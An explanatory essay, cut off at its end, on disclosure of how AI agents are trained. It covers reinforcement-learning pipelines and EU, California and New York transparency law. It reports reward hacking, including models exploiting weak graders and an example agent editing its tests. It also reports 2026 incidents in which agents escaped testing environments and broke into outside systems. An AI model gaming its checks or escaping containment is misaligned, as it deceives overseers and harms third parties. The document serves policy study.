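# Disclosing how AI agents are trained: transparency duties and the case for withholding methods

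## What there is to disclose about how an agent was trained

Training disclosure means telling people outside an AI company what data it used to train a model, what methods it applied and in what order. The European Union, California and New York all have laws that require some of this from developers of advanced models. But some researchers and developers argue against publishing detailed methods for training capable agents. They consider such methods an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm by spreading, because the methods would help other people build dangerous systems. Whether the laws conflict with this concern depends on how much detail a developer gives and who gets to read it.

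An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers make most advanced models, although a few developers are very open about it.

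### From language model to agent

Developers begin with pretraining. They run a neural network over billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly text, and adjust the strengths of its internal connections (its weights) until it predicts the examples well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of information but has not yet been trained to carry out tasks for people.

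All the training described below is post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger. This is much of why post-training methods are worth arguing about.

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. For an agent, an example is a recording of a session in which a person or another model completed a task, and the developer trains the model to produce the same steps. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, treat this as a warm start for further training. Of the three small models they then trained, the one already fine-tuned on 15,000 such recordings finished with the highest score, but it was also the newest, so the recordings may not fully explain its result.

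The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by practice instead of from worked examples. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe its parts. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, often a program and sometimes another language model, that scores each attempt. The training environment consists of the files and software around the model and the actions it can take. In a typical case, the environment is a folder of code with a bug, the instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the software's own tests to check whether they now pass.

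Gandhi and colleagues built one of the simplest versions. The model reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the output, and writes another command, for up to 16 turns. A program then runs tests that the model has never seen and awards 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. The training software collects 16 attempts at each task and changes the model's weights to make the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely.

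How hard each attempt pushes on the weights depends on how the other attempts went. One simple rule appears in Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an account of a full post-training run at Amazon. For a web-search agent they took the score of each attempt, *r*, and subtracted the average score of its group of *G* attempts:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a task pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, though running it took just as much compute.

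The choice of tasks matters as much as the rule. Training raised the share of unseen tasks, like those it trained on, that one of Gandhi and colleagues' models could solve from 10.7% to 53.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of handwritten tasks, the model's score rose from 2.2% to only 3.4%.

### What the know-how consists of

The update rule above and several alternatives to it are public. Developers spend most of their time and money on the tasks and environments, the scoring rules, the tools, the data filtering, the settings, and the order of the steps.

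Tasks and environments are expensive to make well. The people Barber and Denain spoke to mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts with specialist suppliers often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Some developers build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A competitor can therefore learn something about a company's plans from even a bare list of task types.

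Scoring rules cause the most trouble. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and training with a weak grader teaches them to do this. *T1* (2026), which describes a training run on 15,000 terminal tasks, calls the grader the "load-bearing part" of a task. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had one language model generate terminal tasks and another inspect them. The inspecting model judged that 76.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% left the answer in the starting files. Training on the repaired tasks took their model to 65.6% on one benchmark, against 59.8% with the unrepaired ones. On a harder benchmark the gain was 2.3 points, close to the margin of error.

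Some of this knowledge fits in one sentence, even though it took a training run to learn. Chang and colleagues at first gave their search agent a small bonus for putting its final answer in the right format, but they removed the bonus after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

The tools can be simple. The same team's terminal agent had only one, which ran any command and returned the output. Filtering the questions takes more work. For the search agent, the team started with 36,614 questions and dropped those the model could answer without searching. They then dropped those the model never solved or solved at least half the time, leaving about 2,200.

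Settings include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of attempts per task and the limits on an attempt's length. They determine whether training collapses. Ivison and colleagues often saw training collapse after about 300 updates, and were surprised to find that making the simulated computers more reliable could be enough for a run to reach 1,000 updates smoothly.

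The Amazon team trained the model in eight stages: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, terminal work, web search and, last, the overall quality of answers. They put the stages whose scores are easiest to game near the end, so that the model would spend less time training on scores it could exploit. They say that this order worked, but that they haven't shown it to be the best one.

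### Five levels of detail

A developer can describe all this in one line or release it in full. This section distinguishes five levels of detail, using one example throughout. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 terminal tasks and scores every attempt with software tests. The developer, the model and all the particulars below are invented, but the scale is realistic. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained on 37,484 tasks of this kind.

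1. The bare fact that the developer used a method. The invented developer would write: "We used reinforcement learning to improve the model's ability to operate a computer."

2. The categories of task and of scoring. "The model practised on about 40,000 tasks in a command-line terminal. They covered software repair, data processing, the handling of files and logs, and server administration. Automated software tests scored each attempt."

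3. A description of the method, with reasons. "A language model wrote the tasks, because we could not afford to write so many by hand. A stronger model then tried each one, and we threw out those it never solved, since many turned out to be impossible. We fine-tuned on recordings of successful sessions first; without them the model hardly ever succeeded and had nothing to learn from. An attempt scored only if every test passed. When we gave partial credit, the model collected the easy points and stopped. We moved the tests out of its reach after it began to edit them."

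4. Settings, mixtures and filtering rules. "Software repair made up 45% of the tasks, data processing 25%, files and logs 20%, server administration 10%. We fine-tuned on 12,000 recorded sessions. We kept a task in use only while the current model solved it in 1 to 12 of 16 attempts, and checked again every 100 updates. Each of the 600 updates used 256 tasks with 16 attempts apiece, at a learning rate of one in a million. An attempt ended after 64 commands."

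5. The code, environments and scoring rules themselves. Here the developer explains little and hands over files: 40,000 folders, each with an instruction, a script that builds the simulated computer, the tests and a model solution, together with the software that runs the training. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, a buyer would pay between $8 million and $80 million for that many tasks, though a developer that generates them with a language model can pay far less.

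Publications reach every one of these levels. Ivison and colleagues released their data, code and trained models, which is level 5. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) has passages at level 4, which give the learning rate, the 256 prompts and 16 attempts per update, and a rule that keeps a prompt only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Chang and colleagues consider such openness unusual. They complain that most accounts of post-training read like a system card, the public report that a developer issues on a model's training, abilities and safety tests, and that developers are least likely to disclose the details another team would need.

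A recipe is a description detailed enough for a competent team to repeat a training method with much less trial and error. A level 4 disclosure will usually be a recipe. But the levels measure detail, which is only a rough guide to how much a disclosure helps an imitator. The invented developer's remark about partial credit is at level 3, yet it might save a rival more weeks than the learning rate would. A developer can also mix levels, such as by releasing one environment in full and saying almost nothing about the rest.

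### Four readers

Different readers use the same training disclosure for different purposes. The most important readers are the public, companies that build products on a model, regulators, and outside assessors.

Public disclosure reaches users, journalists and academic researchers, but also every competitor and anyone who wants to copy the model for harmful purposes. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call public disclosure the gold standard for accountability but point out this difficulty. They are legal scholars writing mainly about systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending, and the harms they weigh are lost trade secrets and applicants who game the system. Someone building a harmful agent is a different harm, but the problem is similar because public disclosure also reaches people who would misuse the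 information.

Companies that build on a model need to know what it is good for. A firm that wanted to put the invented agent in charge of its servers would care that server administration made up a small part of the training, but would have no use for the learning rate.

Regulators need enough detail to check whether a developer has met its legal duties, and unlike the other readers, they may have the power to demand it. Outside assessors can use the most detail. They are organisations independent of the developer that get confidential access to check its safety claims. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that code, documentation, settings and training data help an auditor design better tests, spot likely problems and trace a fault to its source. In the invented case, an assessor who reads at level 2 that "automated software tests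 scored each attempt" can only take the developer's word that the tests were sound. If the assessor also has the tests, they can look for ones that a model could pass by cheating.

Cofone and Strandburg reject treating an algorithm as either disclosed or not. They divide the choice into what information a developer gives, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. Five levels and four readers alone allow twenty combinations of level and reader. For example, the invented developer might publish at level 2, also give its business customers the shares of each task type, send a regulator levels 3 and 4, and let an assessor examine level 5 on the developer's own machines.

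Publishing to everybody is only one of these options. A law could require the developer to document its filtering rules for a regulator without requiring it to publish them. The European Union's Model Documentation Form takes this approach, specifying who may see each item. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to training processes. The full report would go to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes tiers of access, so that each auditor sees only what the job requires.

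Timing matters because a developer can later publish what it has shown a regulator in confidence, but cannot take back what it has already published. Cofone and Strandburg suggest a similar phased approach, in which finer detail becomes due when earlier, coarser disclosures raise doubts.

Confidential disclosure, however, requires the public to trust the people who read on its behalf. Cofone and Strandburg warn that any such go-between may have interests that differ from the public's, as an auditor paid by the company it audits obviously does. The go-between also has to understand the material. A regulator that receives 40,000 folders of tests but has no staff who can read them learns very little about how the agent came to behave as it does.

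## What European law makes developers document for the regulator

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to document how they trained a model, but most of this documentation goes to officials, not the public. The relevant duties apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

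Article 53 requires developers to draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, publish a summary of the content they used for training, and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

Developers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Examples include help with biological weapons and a loss of human control. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

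In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted under the lead of independent experts, that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories the Commission listed in August 2025, and all six signed every chapter. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Commission says in its guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed.

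### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the technical documentation must contain, which may vary with the model's size and risk. Every developer must describe the training process, including its methods and techniques. The description must cover the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the model is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, the relevance of the different parameters. The documentation also covers the data (its type, origin and quantity, and how the developer selected and cleaned it), the computing power and the energy used.

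The item on what a model is designed to optimise for could reveal a lot about an agent. Reinforcement learning optimises a model for its score, so the developer of the invented terminal agent could answer "passing automated software tests". The developer could also answer "completing users' tasks reliably", which is what it hopes the tests measure. The difference matters whenever a model learns to pass the tests without doing the task, and Annex XI doesn't specify which answer a developer should give.

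For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the measures for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends. On its own, the quoted phrase seems to cover all post-training, since all post-training adapts the model.

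The Code's version of this requirement is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories meet these extra documentation duties through Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter. That measure has no item for fine-tuning in general. The closest item is a detailed description of the model's safety mitigations, and the Code's examples of those include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Training a model to operate a terminal isn't obviously a safety mitigation. A signatory could therefore describe in detail how it trained an agent to refuse to write malware, but only in general terms how it trained the agent to use a computer.

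### The Model Documentation Form

The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can fill in to cover the items Annex XI requires of everyone. One item is a general description of the main steps or stages of the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words. Another covers how and why the developer made its key design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words.

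Tick-boxes beside each item show who may see it. The AI Office and national authorities may see both of these items, but companies that build on the model may not. Neither item is public, although the chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing what they have documented. For several other items, the precision depends on the reader:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
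|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and methods of training | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
| Reasons for key design choices | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | About 300 words | Same | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned and processed data | About 300 words | Same | Same |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
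| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |

Companies that build on the model receive the items meant for them without asking. They can also request further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and signatories promise to answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. Officials receive documentation only on request, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task at that moment. A developer could therefore fill in the training item and keep it on file for years without any official reading it. Signatories keep old versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market, so the AI Office can still request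 the description after something goes wrong.

The Form includes a sample answer to the training item, just under 80 words long. It describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on a dataset of human preferences. The answer names the optimisation algorithm and the number of passes over the data, which is level 4 detail. Otherwise it stays at about level 2, and the only reason it gives is a general wish to make the model useful and aligned with human values. Because the sample describes a chatbot, with no tasks, environments or graders, it gives the developer of an agent little idea of how much to write about them.

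The invented developer might answer as follows:

"We trained the model in three stages. First, it learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text and code. Then we fine-tuned it on recordings of successful command-line sessions. Finally, we used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 command-line tasks in software repair, data processing, file and log handling, and server administration. Automated tests scored each attempt. This last stage optimises the model for passing all the tests in a task. We assumed that a model that passes them has done what the instruction asked. The parameters that mattered most were the difficulty of the tasks and the number of attempts at each."

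To document the reasons for its choices, the developer could give a 50-word version of its level 3 description, explaining why a language model wrote the tasks, why fine-tuning came first and why the developer stopped giving partial credit.

The training item reaches level 2 and includes one assumption that belongs to level 3. The two items together take up about 160 of the recommended 600 words.

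The word limits alone wouldn't keep out a recipe. The earlier level 4 description of this agent took fewer than 80 words, so the developer could add it and still have more than half the space left. The wording of the Form keeps it out, because a general description of the main steps doesn't need a learning rate, and a developer that wants to protect its methods has no reason to volunteer one. A longer training process leaves less room for detail. With eight stages of post-training, as in the Amazon project that Chang and colleagues describe, 400 words allow 50 per stage, even if the developer says nothing about pretraining.

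The Form also doesn't make clear how training environments fit into its items on data. Its examples of data points are words, documents, images and hours of video. A developer could count each of the 40,000 terminal tasks as a data point, or treat the tasks as software and leave them out. If they count as data, the developer must also describe the models and methods that generated them, and must explain in general terms to companies that build on the model how it filtered them. Since developers put so much of their money and effort into environments, officials would probably learn more from a clear rule than from a higher word limit.

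### The Model Report

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise much more for models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. Signatories write a Model Report that explains what the model is, what risks it poses and why they consider those risks acceptable. They send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without being asked.

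Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe at a high level how the developer built the model, including its training method and data, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models on the market. The report must also contain or link to a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

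An official who has both the specification and the training method can compare what the developer wants with what it rewarded in training. Suppose the invented agent's specification forbids tampering with software tests, but its training rewarded only passing them. The developer may have good evidence that the agent leaves the tests alone, but an official who had read only the specification wouldn't know to ask for it.

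The chapter requires far more detail about testing than about training. For every evaluation that bears on systemic risk, the developer must explain how it ran and scored the test and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. The chapter has no similar rule for training, such as one requiring five random tasks from the training environment with their graders. An expert could quickly tell from such tasks whether the graders were sound. These samples would also be level 5 material, though only a tiny part of the whole.

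Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe at a high level the techniques and assets the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how the capabilities of later versions may differ. The invented developer might write that its current agent will generate and check the tasks for the next one. Competitors would like to read such plans. The chapter allows for changes of plan, so an official can't treat the plans as promises.

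Under Measure 7.5, the developer must tell the AI Office about anything in the model's development or use that materially changes the wider picture of systemic risk. The examples are:

- scaling laws (regular relationships between, say, computing power and performance) that suggest new ways to improve models;
- new architectures that materially advance the state of the art in ability or efficiency;
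- training techniques that make it materially easier to spread training over separate computers;
- facts that bear on whether safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

None of the listed items is a new way to train agents by reinforcement learning, but the list only gives examples, and a technique that greatly improved agents would seem to fit the general duty. However, the developer is the first to judge whether a technique fits, and the AI Office may find it hard to notice an omission.

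Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think their safety justification no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. If they plan to release such a change, they must finish the update first. For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due for release in less than a month.

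Measure 7.7 bars developers from redacting the AI Office's copy unless a national security law that applies to them requires it. For an American company, that could be an American law. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification for accepting the risks and the information under Measure 7.5, so the developer has to report an important new technique on time even if its general account of training is late.

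The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to mention the training method, the plans for the next six months or any new technique. If the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary.

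So the items that would most help a competitor or an imitator go only to the AI Office. Someone who opposes publishing training methods could accept all of these measures, as long as the AI Office keeps the reports secret. A supporter of disclosure has more to object to, because most of what the regulator itself receives about training is at level 2 or 3, and the public may get only level 1 or nothing.

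### Confidentiality and the public summary

Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive this information, whether in the Form or in Model Reports, to keep it confidential. They must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information, and have adequate cybersecurity. Developers submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission provides to keep them confidential and unaltered in transit. The legal duty doesn't guarantee that officials can protect the documents after they arrive.

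The only training document every developer must publish is a summary of training content, which follows an AI Office template. It covers the material that went into the model, not what the developer did with it. The template defines broad sources of data, including web crawling, user data, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties and synthetic data, which the developer generates itself or has generated for it. If the invented developer counts its terminal tasks as training content, they would fall under synthetic data. A reader would then learn that the developer had generated some training material, but not that it had scored the model with software tests or that the model had tried to edit those tests.

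Many developers have published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Copyright holders care about the summaries because they want to know whether a developer used their work. Even a complete summary would do very little to explain why an agent behaves as it does.

### The open-source exemption

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to draw up the technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights along with information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

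Open-source models are exempt on the reasoning that a developer who gives a model away has already been open about it. This is right for some items in the Form. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, examine its architecture and test what it can do, so a confidential form with the same facts would add little.

The reasoning behind the exemption is wrong about the training process, because nobody can read from a model's weights which tasks a developer used, how it scored them or why it dropped partial credit. Researchers who studied the model's behaviour might infer that it was trained in a terminal, but they would have trouble learning much more. After a full release like that of Ivison and colleagues, the AI Office would have nothing left to ask about the method. But a developer that released a similar agent's weights and said nothing about its training would get the same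 exemption.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who release a model as open source must still publish a summary of its training data, because the release doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data (recital 104). The same reasoning applies to training methods, but the lawmakers didn't extend it to them.

Concern about spreading dangerous methods doesn't justify the exemption either, because the Form is confidential. The only remaining justification is that it saves paperwork, which matters to a university group or a small company. But the recommended length for the two items on the training process and the reasons for it is only 600 words combined. An exemption that dropped the items anyone can check by downloading the model, but still required those two, would give small developers little extra work.

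The exception for systemic risk closes the gap for the most capable open models, as long as the Act identifies them correctly. It may not, because the main test is the amount of computing used in training, while developers increasingly improve agents through post-training. A relatively small open model could become good at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computer networks, and stay below the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter asked the Commission to explore thresholds that take ability into account. Their main worry, however, was that the present threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, most of them no longer among the most advanced.

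Many companies post-train someone else's open model. If a company changes the model enough to count as the developer of the new version, the transparency chapter requires it to document only the change. For an agent, this leaves out little of importance, because the model learned to act during that change. But if the company also releases the new version under an open licence, the exemption can apply again, and then neither company has to describe its training to anyone.

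### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

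The AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these don't give it what it needs, it can make a formal request. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission ask for the documentation described above or for any additional information it needs to assess whether a developer complies. Of these routes, only the power to request additional information could give the AI Office access to level 4 or 5 of a training method. That power probably wouldn't justify a demand for the invented developer's learning rate, but it might well justify one for the software tests if the developer had told the AI Office that its agent couldn't cheat on them.

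The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information", and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. More than 30 companies worldwide received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the AI Office expected companies to have drafted their documentation by then.

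Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had questioned some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the summary of training content or hadn't answered informal enquiries. None of the questions she described was about how a developer had trained an agent to act.

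A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from the Commission can face a fine. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply at all risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request.

The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised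 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Its questions, listed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, what the companies had since changed in their safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The monitoring question comes closer to training methods than any of the earlier ones, because how readable a model's written reasoning is depends partly on how the developer trained it. The Code gives less readable reasoning as an example of what belongs in a Model Report.

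Serious incidents can also bring training details to the AI Office. Signatories promise to analyse the root cause of a serious incident, including the factors that contributed to what the model did. If an agent broke into a computer because its training had rewarded getting past obstacles, a proper analysis would have to include that cause. This could require more detail about one part of the training than the Form requires about the whole process.

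The AI Office still has to judge whether what it receives is true. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. Verification takes staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

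By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In public, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The cases may depend on how far the Act's exemption for research extends, which also affects training documentation. Both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and signatories promise to have the Form complete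 when a model goes on the market. They also promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a developer that trained a powerful agent and kept it for its own research might never have to fill in a Form or write a Model Report for it. The AI Office might then learn of the agent only from the report on a released model, where the developer has to say which techniques and other AI models it plans to use over the next six months.

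## What California and New York make developers publish

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish much more about safety than the EU does, but almost nothing about training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, deals with catastrophic risk, and its AB 2013, passed a year earlier, deals with training data. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

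### What SB 53 makes public

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used to train them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

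Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- deciding which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- reducing the risks it finds;
- reviewing those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
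- having outsiders assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to serious incidents;
- making sure that its staff follow these procedures;
- managing risks from its own internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

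Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The developer of the invented terminal agent could write:

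"We released the model on 2 March. It works in English and produces text, including terminal commands. We intend it for software repair, data processing and server administration. Customers may use it only on computers they have permission to operate."

A small developer would need to publish only those 40 words, a web address and a contact form. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model. It can include all of this in a system card.

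These items don't include the training method. The section of the law that sets out the publishing duties, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, doesn't contain the word "training". The method can become part of the required disclosures only through the framework. If the invented developer promised in its framework to check its software tests for ways to cheat before every training run, its transparency report would have to summarise whether it had done so. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and it may redact what it publishes, for instance to protect trade secrets.

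SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A false account of how a developer trained its agent would break the rule only if it misled people about one of these subjects.

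### What SB 53 sends to officials

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

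These summaries matter because a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps to itself. If the invented developer used its agent only to write its own software, the confidential summary might be the only regular document about the agent that anyone outside the company received. The summary would cover the risks of using the agent, but it could leave out how the developer trained it.

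Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
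- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars will usually fall outside the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

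Training details could also reach officials through a whistleblower. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not stop them from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An engineer who builds graders might know much more than these employees about how an agent learned to break into computers, but might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

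### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Counting post-training can determine whether SB 53 applies to an agent's developer. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 applies. The definition doesn't mention computing used to prepare for training. If a larger model wrote and tested the tasks, the developer could argue that this work doesn't count, even though it may have made the training much more effective.

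The threshold may now leave out some of the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, assess internal use or report incidents for a model below the threshold, though SB 53 encourages it to report incidents. If the company has trained or started training even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern only its frontier models. The whistleblower rules also cover dangers from its smaller general models. A company that has never started training a model above the threshold has no duties under SB 53, whatever its models can do.

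A developer below the threshold can publish a system card voluntarily. But the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a false claim about the risks of a smaller model might not violate SB 53. Readers may not be able to tell whether the ban applies, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered. The department can only make recommendations, so a new threshold would need new legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape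 how California manages the risks of frontier models for years.

### The twelve items of AB 2013

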